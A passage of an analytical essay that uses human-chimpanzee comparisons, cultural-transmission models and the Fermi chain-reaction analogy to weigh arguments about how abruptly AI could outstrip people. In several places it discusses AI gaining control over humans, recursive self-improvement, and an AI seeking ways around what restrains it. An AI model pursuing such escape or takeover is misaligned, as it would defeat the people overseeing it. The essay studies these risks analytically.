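Brain growth is a better example because a small change there can add something. The cells that give rise to neurons first multiply by dividing in two, so each extra round of division doubles their number. Getting 3.3 times as many cells takes log₂ 3.3, or about 1.7, extra rounds. This requires only a delay in the switch from multiplying to making neurons, with no new kind of cell. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* proposes a mechanism of this sort and cites experiments on organoids, small clumps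 of brain tissue grown from stem cells, in which one phase of the division cycle lasted 17.5 hours in human cells and 12.8 in chimpanzee cells. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the human brain is large mainly because its fast foetal growth continues into infancy, after changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes.

Researchers still dispute which genes did this. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* argues for a short stretch of protein-coding DNA that humans carry in many more copies than other primates do, though the evidence is largely a correlation between copy number and brain size. In *Evolution at Two Levels in Humans and Chimpanzees* (1975), Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson found the two species' proteins so alike that they looked to gene regulation to explain the differences between the species, meaning when, where and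 how strongly each gene is active.

Bostrom is therefore probably right that few of the changes were complicated, but chimpanzee and human minds could still be far apart. To find out, researchers have to give both species the same problems.

### Chimpanzees and children on the same tests

In the largest comparison of this kind, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward hidden under a cup while the experimenter moved the cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze, understanding a pointing finger, or copying a demonstrated way of getting a reward out of a tube.

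On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% correct, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. The children outscored the chimpanzees only on the social tasks, which suggests that they don't simply have more of a single general intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that the rest of human intelligence develops from what those skills let them learn.

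An obvious objection to the 2007 study is that it compared chimpanzees, many of them much older, with children of two and a half, who lack most adult human abilities. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (2014), by Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, compared children of two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and the apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children did better than the apes, which had improved little. The 2007 study tested children shortly before this gap opened, so the tie it found does not prove that individual reasoning is equal in the two species.

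Testing adults would create a different problem, because an educated adult draws on thousands of years of other people's discoveries. Researchers use small children partly to reduce that advantage. Even so, the children in these studies had grown up in families and were tested by a member of their own species, whereas most of the apes were orphans in sanctuaries. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argue in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* (2019) that such differences in upbringing and testing can produce apparent differences between species. This problem weakens the social result more than the physical one.

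In a famous experiment, a chimpanzee seems to have outperformed people at remembering numerals. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals at scattered positions on a touchscreen and then covered them with white squares (*Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, 2007). The chimpanzees and people tested had to remember which numeral was under each square and touch the squares in numerical order. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% of trials right whether the numerals stayed up for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. University students did as well as Ayumu at 650 milliseconds but fell to about 40% at 210, which is too short to move the eyes around the screen.

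Ayumu had practised for years, however, and the students had not. In *Memory for the Order of Briefly Presented Numerals in Humans as a Function of Practice* (2009), Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. In 2010, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson also found that the chimpanzee advantage disappeared once people had practised. The claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, which Vinding repeats in passing in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, is therefore too strong. Ayumu's performance is still impressive, since he learned the order of the numerals and could hold five of them in mind after seeing them for a fifth of a second.

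Lewis Dean, Rachel Kendal and colleagues tested groups instead of individuals in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). Their puzzle box had three stages. Sliding a door gave a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial opened the way to the best. Each stage built on the one before, so an animal that copied a neighbour's solution could then improve it. After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage and four others reached the second. No capuchin monkey reached the third stage in 53 hours. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-old children, at least two members reached the third stage within two and a half hours.

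The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Children who received more of this help tended to get further. Chimpanzees mostly worked for themselves, and Dean and colleagues saw no teaching among them. The experiment doesn't show whether helping each other made the children more successful or whether they helped each other because they understood the box better. The gap between the children's results and the chimpanzees' was far wider than any on Herrmann's physical tasks.

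More recent work has narrowed the gap in reasoning. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, asked whether chimpanzees follow the latest clue or weigh it against earlier ones. Flam (2025), in *Chimps can do something that AI can't*, describes five experiments, each with between 15 and 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The chimpanzees chose between containers that might have food in them. Sometimes they saw the food through a window, which is strong evidence, and sometimes they only heard something rattle when an experimenter shook the container, which is weaker evidence. After choosing, they got a clue pointing to the other container and could switch.

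The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to stay when it was weaker, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts. A simple rule such as "prefer what you see to what you hear" might explain that pattern, but the fifth experiment is harder to explain this way. ScienceAlert reports that the experimenters showed the chimpanzees that an earlier clue had been false, because the slice of apple was a picture stuck to the window or the rattle came from a stone. The chimpanzees then changed their minds more often and went back to the more reliable clue. To do so, they had to remember why they had preferred a container as well as which one they had preferred.

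This is a real similarity in how the two species reason, and philosophers long denied that any nonhuman animal could reason this way. We can infer less from it about how much reasoning chimpanzees can do. The problems involved a couple of containers and a few clues that each chimpanzee saw or heard in person, while a human jury may weigh weeks of testimony about events that none of its members witnessed.

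### What the key difference might be

Researchers who accept these results still disagree about what sets humans apart. Herrmann and colleagues argue that social learning matters most. Their explanation fits the results from the 2007 test battery and the puzzle box. It does not require a large difference in individual reasoning, because a child who copies well can learn most of what it needs from others.

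Others think the key is language. Herbert Terrace and colleagues taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, whose longest utterance was 16 signs and mostly repeated a request for an orange. They concluded in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979) that Nim was not putting sentences together. Apes understand more language than they can produce. In a 1993 study by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, a bonobo called Kanzi carried out about 72% of some 660 spoken requests, many of them odd and new to him, while a two-year-old girl carried out 66%. But the girl went on to speak in full sentences and Kanzi did not. Vinding describes this difference in language as a step from zero to one, since wild chimpanzees have no symbolic language and every human society has one.

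Language may also have changed the anatomy of the brain. Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, is important for speech. *Morphological evolution of language-relevant brain areas* compares one part of it in the two species after fitting chimpanzee brains to the human template. On the left side, the fitted chimpanzee version was about 2,300 cubic millimetres and the human one 3,800, so this part seems to have grown more than the brain's general enlargement would explain. The human figure varies widely from person to person, so the exact ratio should be treated with caution.

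In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli propose a third answer: only humans reason about relations as such. Suppose a chimpanzee sees two identical cups and has to match them with either two identical shoes or a shoe and a ball. The right answer is the two shoes, which share only the relation "same" with the cups. Some chimpanzees solve problems like this, particularly after learning to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different". Penn and colleagues suspect that these chimpanzees succeed by noticing how varied each display looks. If the tokens do help chimpanzees grasp the relation, Penn and colleagues' account moves closer to the one based on language, because a word for a relation lets the mind handle it like an object.

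In *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that humans can take in, hold and combine more information than other species, and that this one quantitative difference produces the apparent differences in kind. A mind that can keep track of only two things at once will never learn a rule that relates three, however long it practises, so a little more capacity can make a whole class of rules learnable. On this view, the experiments behind the other theories share a flaw, because tests of grammar, imitation and relational reasoning all make heavy demands on memory and attention. A species with less of either would fail them even if it lacked no specific ability.

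Cantlon and Piantadosi's idea of a general advantage fits neuroscientists' finding that the human brain has more of the same parts. It also explains why children drew ahead on physical tasks between two and four, as their memory and attention grew. But those children had also been taught for two more years, so the social account would predict the same gain. The two-year-olds' results are harder for Cantlon and Piantadosi to explain, because a general advantage should have shown up in the physical tasks as well, unless those tasks were too easy to reveal it.

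Upbringing alone does not explain the gap between chimpanzee and human minds. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, and for nine months raised her alongside their baby son, with the same clothes, meals and affection. Gua was ahead of the boy at first in tasks such as using a spoon, but she never learned to say a word, while the boy began to imitate her food calls. Human brains can make use of a human upbringing in a way that chimpanzee brains cannot. Experiments have not settled whether this is because humans are more inclined to copy, have a special ability for language or just have more mental capacity. These explanations overlap, since a better memory makes both copying and talking easier.

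### Whether one scale can rank minds

Calling the distance between two minds small requires a scale, and Yudkowsky describes one in a 2008 chapter. He writes that on a scale with room for mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, the village idiot and Einstein would be almost the same point, though people tend to place them at opposite ends because they compare humans only with each other. An AI that climbed this scale steadily might therefore go from below the village idiot to above Einstein very quickly. Vinding reports a version with numbers, in which rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher.

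Nobody has derived those numbers from a test, so Vinding tries the idea on chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A beginner starts at around 300, and the highest rating anyone has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding puts perfect play at about 3,600. The human range therefore spans about 2,600 points, with only about 700 above the best human, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's picture. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997, while their hardware became about a million times more powerful.

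The arithmetic is worth checking. For a player who is D points weaker, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

With D = 700 this is 1 / (1 + 56.2), or about 1.7%. Vinding gives 1.5%, close to the 1.6% that results from the exact gap of 718 points. The estimate of 3,600 as the rating for perfect play is less reliable. By 2025 Stockfish was already rated above 3,600 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which are based on games between programs, and programmers were still improving it. These ratings are not strictly comparable with human ones, but 3,600 is probably too low, since an imperfect program has passed it.

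If the ceiling were a few hundred points higher, the human range would still be much the wider of the two. The counterexample has two more serious problems. First, most of the gap between 300 and 2,882 comes from learning and practice, whereas Einstein and the village idiot were supposed to differ in their brains. A clever person who learned the rules of chess yesterday is still a beginner. Second, chess leaves little room to do better than the best humans. Perfect play on both sides probably leads to a draw, so even a very intelligent player can only avoid mistakes and punish the opponent's. Nobody knows where the ceiling is in fields such as engineering or persuasion.

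The chess figures also give little reason to think people could keep control of AI. A gap of 700 rating points is small compared with the human range, yet the weaker player scores less than two points in a hundred games. If an AI were ahead of people by only that much in some contest that mattered, people would nearly always lose. Vinding's work is good evidence against the claim that all humans are nearly alike in ability, but the second species argument does not depend on that claim.

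Vinding has another objection to the idea that AI would stand above people as people stand above chimpanzees. Chimpanzees cannot form the idea of physics or politics, whereas humans already understand a great deal about any possible machine. It must obey the laws of physics, it cannot send signals faster than light, and game theory applies to any rivals it has. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, and that humans do not have this limitation. This is a fair reply to those who call a superintelligence incomprehensible. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because a chess grandmaster knows all the rules and can read how Stockfish chooses its moves, but still loses to it.

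Some critics reject the scale altogether. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whom Flam interviewed, compares intelligence to nobility, an idea that conflated social rank with good character and treated the mixture as inborn. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the case in more detail. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well in some and badly in others. A single score requires deciding how much each task counts. One scheme of weights might give a system 3.56, and another equally sensible one might give it a very different score. The claim that an intelligence "grows exponentially" assumes such a score, so the problem affects talk of an intelligence explosion as well as comparisons between species.

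The evidence on whether abilities rise and fall together in apes is mixed. When Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their results in 2010, they found no single general factor behind the scores of either the children or the chimpanzees. In 2014, Hopkins and colleagues did find one in another group of chimpanzees, and estimated that about half the variation in it was inherited. Even a strong general factor within one species would not provide a scale for comparing species, just as a formula that predicts people's weight from their height would not work for snakes.

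Still, one can sometimes rank two minds without weighting the tasks. If A does at least as well as B on every task, A ranks at least as high under any weighting. Adult humans come close to meeting this condition against chimpanzees, since people can match Ayumu with practice. But measuring how much more intelligent humans are requires weights, and the third premise is a claim about how far apart the two minds are. It is easier to defend if "small" describes the changes that made the human brain, a threefold enlargement of much the same organ in 7 or 8 million years, rather than the difference in what the two species can think.

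It may be unclear whether AI ranks above or below humans, since it can be ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls human minds "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI has a different architecture and history and so has different strengths and blind spots. An image classifier can label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such a mistake is no better evidence about its other abilities than optical illusions are about ours. But some tasks matter more than others for gaining control. An AI that was very bad at recognising strawberries but much better than people at strategy, persuasion and engineering would be more dangerous than one with the opposite strengths and weaknesses, whatever their average scores.

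## How a small difference could have a very large effect

The changes that made the human brain may have been small, but they led to a large difference in power between humans and chimpanzees. A threshold would explain how, if there is a level of ability at which a small further increase has a much larger effect than earlier increases did. Researchers have looked for such a threshold in how accurately people copy skills from each other, in how many kinds of problem a single set of mental abilities can handle, and in whether better thinking leads to further improvements in thinking.

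### Copying skills

Suppose a learner copies a skill correctly with probability p (the copying fidelity) and then becomes the next learner's only teacher. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is

1 / (1 − p).

That gives 10 attempts at p = 0.90, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), an essay on how abruptly AI might improve, uses the step from 0.90 to 0.95 to suggest how a species could suddenly get much more out of culture. Halving the error rate makes a skill last twice as long, so people have twice as long to improve it.

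The chain lengthens faster and faster as p rises, but there is no threshold at any particular value. The chain also relies on a single line of teachers, and *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) showed why that hardly ever works. If everyone learns from one randomly chosen person, the share of the group with the skill is multiplied by p each generation. With p = 0.9, a skill that everybody once had would survive in only about 0.5% of people after 50 generations. Enquist and colleagues judge a fidelity as high as 0.9 to be rare in humans and rarer in other animals. Even birdsong, which young birds learn from several tutors, has an error rate of 15–25% per generation.

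Having several teachers creates a real threshold. If a share x of the group has the skill, and each learner tries once with each of n randomly chosen teachers, the share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − px)ⁿ.

In a very large group, the skill lasts only if pn is greater than 1, so with two teachers p must be above 0.5. If p is 0.49, the group eventually loses the skill. If p is 0.51, the share of people who have the skill settles at about 8%, and if p is 0.60, it settles at about 56%. A small group can lose any skill by chance, but Enquist and colleagues found that even in small groups a slight rise in p can turn a short-lived skill into a "virtually immortal" one.

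Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated groups that could both keep skills and improve them. Each group started with two of ten possible basic skills. At each of 5,000 steps, it either invented another basic skill, combined two skills it had, modified one or lost one. Groups were more likely to lose their less useful skills.

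When the probability of a loss was above 0.5, groups went through periods with no culture. At 0.5 they accumulated a little. At 0.4 the number, complexity and usefulness of their skills all jumped, and at lower rates culture seemed certain to accumulate. On its own, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combining skills explained 30%, and the rate of inventing basic skills had no significant effect.

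A threshold near 0.5 is unsurprising given the set-up. If more than half of all events are losses, a group loses skills faster than it gains them. At 0.4, gains outnumber losses by three to two, which can leave up to 1,000 skills after 5,000 steps. Lewis and Laland therefore ran a second set of simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. Inventing basic skills may have mattered so little partly because the model had only ten to invent, although results were similar with twenty.

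A more serious limitation is that the simulation does not model copying itself. Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity, so a loss rate of 0.5 does not mean that learners get half their copies right. They also acknowledged that no data existed on typical copying fidelity in different species, so nobody could say which side of the threshold chimpanzees were on, or by how much. Experiments with people at least support the general idea. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) reviews studies in which chains of participants made things like paper aeroplanes and baskets and passed on what they had learned. Their products were more likely to improve when participants could teach or talk to each other. In some studies, the products could improve without anyone understanding why a design worked.

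### Two percentage points over 500 generations

A simple calculation shows how keeping knowledge and adding to it can combine. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose each generation retains a fraction p of its knowledge and adds new knowledge equal to a fraction b of what it started with. The total then changes by a factor of p + b every generation. With b = 0.04, these are the results for two groups that start with the same amount:

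| | p = 0.95 | p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor per generation | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| After 10 generations | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| After 100 generations | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| After 500 generations | 0.007 | 145 |

At 25 years each, 500 generations is 12,500 years, roughly the time since farming began. After ten generations, the two groups would differ little. After 500, one has less than 1% of the knowledge it started with, and the other has 145 times what it started with.

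This result depends on the assumption that people who know more also invent more. If each generation instead adds a fixed amount a, its knowledge settles at a/(1 − p), which is 20a at p = 0.95 and about 33a at p = 0.97. The same improvement in copying then increases knowledge by only two thirds, and there is no threshold.

It is also unrealistic to keep p constant as knowledge grows. Andersson (2013), in *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems*, notes that half a skill is usually not half as useful as the whole, so a learner has to get all the parts right. The fidelity of the whole skill is the product of the fidelities of its parts. For a skill with ten parts, the overall fidelity is 90% if learners copy each part with 99% accuracy, 60% at 95% accuracy and only 35% at 90%. Small differences in accuracy therefore matter more for complicated skills, which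 supports the threshold argument. But a culture also becomes harder to pass on as it becomes more complicated, so growth may stall. In Andersson's simulations, high fidelity alone did not prevent crashes, and Andersson suggests that teaching helped by making skills more robust to errors.

*Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011) notes that inventions come in separate steps that depend on earlier ones. People needed a number system before they could invent algebra, and James Watt modified an existing steam engine rather than inventing one. Losing one essential step could do far more damage than losing an equal amount of other knowledge. The number of people who share the knowledge also matters, since a larger group is less likely to lose a skill by accident.

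The threshold may be hard to reach. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 0.85, if most individuals already learned from others. When they started out learning mostly by themselves, the required fidelity rose to nearly 100%, since copying does an animal little good if its neighbours know nothing worth copying. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that strict conditions for the evolution of accurate copying could explain why many species learn socially but so few build on what they learn. A small improvement in copying has an enormous effect only in a species that is already close to the threshold.

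### Abilities that extend to new fields

In the case for generality, the threshold lies in what an individual brain can learn. In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky responds to an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, arguing that building a nuclear plant takes nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and that natural selection never prepared any animal, including humans, for each of these separately. It favoured human ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other, and the abilities behind those skills happened to work for physics and engineering too.

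Yudkowsky infers from this that small changes in the design of a mind can open up many fields at once. Like Bostrom, he reasons that evolution had little time to make changes, so a fairly small addition to an ape's brain must have been enough. The extra mental capacity in Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory is one candidate for that addition.

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but it is easy to write one that shows what he is assuming. Let g be a mind's general ability, and suppose it can learn field i once g reaches some level hᵢ. Then

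N(g) = the number of fields for which hᵢ ≤ g.

If 100 fields had required levels spread evenly from 1 to 100, raising g from 50 to 53 would open three more. If 80 of the required levels were between 51 and 53, the same increase would open 80. Yudkowsky's argument requires the levels to bunch together like this, which would presumably happen because the fields all draw on a few shared abilities such as planning and abstraction.

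The best evidence for bunching is that people can learn calculus even though their ancestors had no use for it. But modern students get a lot of help from notation, textbooks and teachers. People with brains much like ours went hundreds of thousands of years without metallurgy, so in practice people took up the fields one by one. Yudkowsky allows for this, saying that people also needed new mental tools but could add them without a new kind of brain. A general brain then explains why people could eventually do physics, but this doesn't show that the brain mattered more than the tools.

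It is also unclear how general human intelligence is. In Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that a mind at the human level can think any possible thought. If that were true, an AI could be faster than people but could never surpass them as people surpass chimpanzees. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky replies that some people can probably never understand linear algebra. With endless time and paper, such a person could work through every step of a simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann and still not understand it, so being able to carry out any computation is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky instead says that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, which leaves room for minds that are more general still.

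The human example shows that many fields can open up together, but not that AI must develop this way. Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that AI systems such as the language model GPT-3 had a broad but shallow generality that no animal has. He also agreed that progress may look different when developers aim for generality, which evolution came across by accident. Christiano goes further and argues that the human jump was abrupt only because evolution had not been selecting for technology before.

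### Reinvesting the gains

The reinvestment model is the closest to Good's intelligence explosion because it describes a mind that repeatedly improves its own abilities. Yudkowsky uses a number from reactor physics to explain when this improvement would become a runaway process.

A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it and release more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron gives rise to in the next round, so after n rounds one neutron has become kⁿ on average. When k is below 1, a stray neutron starts a family that dies out after reaching a total size of

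1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k),

the same expression as for the chain of copied skills. When k is above 1, the total grows without limit. The difference can look trivial. After 10,000 rounds, k = 0.999 reduces the number of neutrons by a factor of about 22,000, while k = 1.001 increases it by about the same factor.

On December 2, 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and colleagues at the University of Chicago became the first people to get k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, above 1 in a pile of uranium and graphite. They controlled the reaction with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and pulled one rod out a little at a time. At first the neutron level rose after each pull and then steadied. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and this time the level kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until they shut the reaction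 down. Over those 14 doublings it rose about 16,000-fold, even though k was only 1.0006.

How fast the reaction grows also depends on how long each round takes. With k = 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,155 rounds. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the Chicago pile appeared late, because they were released only when fragments of split atoms broke down. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as these late neutrons arrived, which gave Fermi time to control it. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

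Yudkowsky uses the pile to explain a kind of process in which a tiny change in one number makes the difference between fading out and growing explosively. This isn't evidence that minds work the same way, and he says in a footnote that "No argument by analogy is intended". Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of bricks would take k past 1, because he understood neutrons and uranium. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much easier it becomes to improve a mind as the mind gets better. An AI might also look for ways around whatever was holding it back, which uranium bricks can't do when someone inserts a cadmium rod.

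For AI, we can think of k as the size of the next improvement divided by the size of the last one. Yudkowsky sets out three possibilities. If k is below 1, the process fizzles because thinking harder brings too little improvement. Suppose, for example, that w units of work improve a system by ln w. With w = 1,000, the gain is 6.908. Adding that gain to the work and trying again raises the total gain only to 6.915, and further attempts add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI improves steadily, much as the world economy grows. If k is far above 1 and the rounds are short, the AI's intelligence explodes.

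k may not stay constant as it does in the reactor example, because the early improvements may be the easy ones. If k starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.02 each round, the improvements grow for ten rounds, reach 2.8 times the size of the first and then start to shrink. Starting above the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that improvements will keep growing for long or that the total gain will be very large. Yudkowsky needs some reason to think that returns on intelligence stay high, and he looks for it in human evolution.

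### What can be learned from brain growth

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms so that it can do the same thinking with 19%. If our ancestors already thought as well as they needed to, natural selection should have favoured a smaller brain and used the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Similarly, someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. But brains grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that extra neurons still produced more useful thinking and that more thinking still helped people survive and have children. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases where greater efficiency in using a resource leads people to use more of it.

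This is a clever argument, but it supports less than it may seem to. Let E be the energy the brain uses, a the efficiency of its algorithms and c the cost of each unit of energy to the rest of the body. The amount of thinking is then aE. If its benefit is m log(aE), where m measures how much thinking matters for survival, natural selection should favour the brain size at which the benefit of one more unit of energy, m/E, equals its cost c. That gives

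E = m/c.

With logarithmic returns on thinking, the best brain size does not depend on the efficiency a, so better algorithms would not change it. If returns levelled off faster than a logarithm, better algorithms would shrink the brain. If the benefit instead rose with the square root of aE, the best brain size would be proportional to a, so tripling the efficiency would triple the brain. Returns would still diminish, since doubling the benefit would take four times as much thinking. Brain growth is therefore evidence against very sharply diminishing returns, but milder ones could have produced it just as well.

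The equation also shows that brains could have grown without better algorithms, because thinking became more valuable (a higher m) or energy became easier to get (a lower c). Social competition would make thinking more valuable, and food that was hard to find could do the same. A richer diet could make energy easier to get. Researchers still disagree about whether social or ecological factors mattered more. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015) calls the evidence for the role of ecology relatively weak and finds social explanations more promising. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that primate brain size was consistently associated with ecological factors, particularly diet, but also found some support for social pressures.

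The difficulty of finding food and the complexity of social life may matter to different degrees for different parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) uses the distance primates travel each day as a sign of how hard it is to find food, and population density as a sign of how complicated their social lives are. Distance predicted whole-brain size better than density did, but the two predicted the size of the frontal pole, the area at the very front of the brain, about equally well.

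The cause of brain growth matters because competition can make small differences in intelligence unusually valuable. If rewards go to whoever is slightly cleverer than the others, brains can keep growing even when the extra thinking does little to help people control anything besides each other. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this objection. He writes that if our ancestors preferred mates who seemed even slightly smarter, we should lower our estimate of how much the same mental advantage would help an AI working on a scientific problem, where being slightly better brings no such reward.

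Comparisons between living primates cannot settle what happened in one lineage. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that human brain expansion was a unique event that nobody can repeat as an experiment. It proposes turning each hypothesis into a model that predicts how brains and bodies would have grown, then comparing the predictions with the fossil evidence. In one such model, described in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), brains expanded because individuals faced a larger share of ecological challenges, such as finding food alone, and because returns on learning went from strongly to weakly diminishing. This fits Yudkowsky's view that returns did not collapse, although in the model they still diminished. The 2024 paper suggests that culture may have caused the switch by giving people more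 to learn, which would make brain growth partly a result of the copying loop.

Yudkowsky says that the growth of the brain reveals "very little quantitatively" about returns on brain size. His firmest conclusion is that large gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware, since getting from early two-legged apes to humans did not take a hundred times as much brain. That rules out one argument for a fizzle, but it doesn't establish whether k would be above or below 1 for an AI.

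### Which loop would operate in AI

Improved copying leads to runaway growth only when existing knowledge helps people invent more. A more general brain can open many fields at once without a feedback loop, but people get from handaxes to reactors only if what they learn in one field helps them in the next. The reinvestment model consists entirely of such a loop. The small difference between humans and chimpanzees had a very large effect because each gain helped produce further gains, so anyone who expects a small lead to do the same for AI has to explain what the feedback loop would be.

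A small difference in AI can't have a large effect simply by working as it did in humans. Some inventions do speed up later invention, and *Game-Changing Innovations* (2016) simulates how they can produce abrupt changes in a culture. But developers can already copy a trained AI exactly, so it doesn't need to get better at copying as our ancestors did. Yudkowsky considers the objection that humans owe most of their success to crossing a threshold once, when they became able to share and accumulate knowledge, and that no AI could repeat this gain. He replies that people may be only 1% of the way past that threshold, since they cannot transfer whole skills directly from one brain to another. But he also admits that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than everything after it.

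The feedback loop Yudkowsky names is AI research done by AI. For this loop to keep accelerating, he assumes that an AI can find major improvements that its human inventors missed, that it can make them with computing power it already has or can quickly rent, and that it can keep reinvesting the gains until it is far ahead of people. The second assumption keeps each round of improvement short. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, just as the chain reaction in the Chicago pile grew slowly because it depended on delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky therefore expects the AI to prefer small, quick improvements, and observes that a gain of 0.1% every hour adds up to far more than a hundredfold gain once a year. Compounded over the 8,760 hours in a year, the hourly gain is about 6,300-fold, provided that the last improvement is as easy to find as the first.

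## Whether AI development would show the same jump

The human case would be a poor guide to AI if humans pulled ahead of the other apes abruptly for a reason that has nothing to do with how people build machines. Paul Christiano proposes such a reason in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which is about takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Chimpanzees need little toolmaking, hardly any teaching and no science, so natural selection did little to make them better at these things. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills could go unused for millions of years. When the skills became useful in one lineage, those changes spread quickly, which looks like a jump. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along, so they should adopt each simple improvement soon after it becomes possible, and progress should be smoother. Ngo named this the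 changing selection pressures argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

An obvious reply is that selection always favoured survival and reproduction, and taking over the planet has been very good for both. Christiano answers that selection can't favour skills for benefits that come many generations later. It also acts on individuals, and a person who passes on a useful technique gains much less than the group does.

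Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year; at 3% a year, it takes 23 years. Even the "slow" scenario would therefore be an economic upheaval, and Ngo points out that it is far faster than any mainstream forecast. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the world would have a few years of very powerful AI before it had overwhelmingly powerful AI.

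### How much one jump can tell us

Christiano also argues that there is a limit to how much the human jump should change our minds. Let s be the probability, estimated before considering the evidence from apes, that selection pressures would shift as he describes and cause a jump. The probability of a jump is then at least s even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, and at most 1 if intelligence is prone to jumps. Seeing a jump can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is prone to jumps by at most 1/s.

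Suppose someone starts out 20% confident (odds of 1 to 4) that intelligence is prone to jumps. The human case can raise that to at most 33% if s is 0.5, or 71% if s is 0.1. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky in effect replies that s is small, because a theory that explains away the few inconvenient facts we have is often unlikely to begin with. Nobody has a good way to estimate s.

### Most of the technology and little of the impact

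Yudkowsky objects mainly to another of Christiano's claims, that the slightly worse AI preceding an incredibly intelligent one will already transform the world. He agrees that a slightly worse AI will come first, but argues that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability, and that one with 95% of the ability need not have anywhere near 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the impact on their surroundings.

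He also gives examples from business. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. These examples are weaker than they look, because online shops and currencies both attract users partly by already having users, so a slightly worse one can lose nearly everything. In other industries the precursors did well. For example, the steam engines that Watt improved on were already pumping water out of mines.

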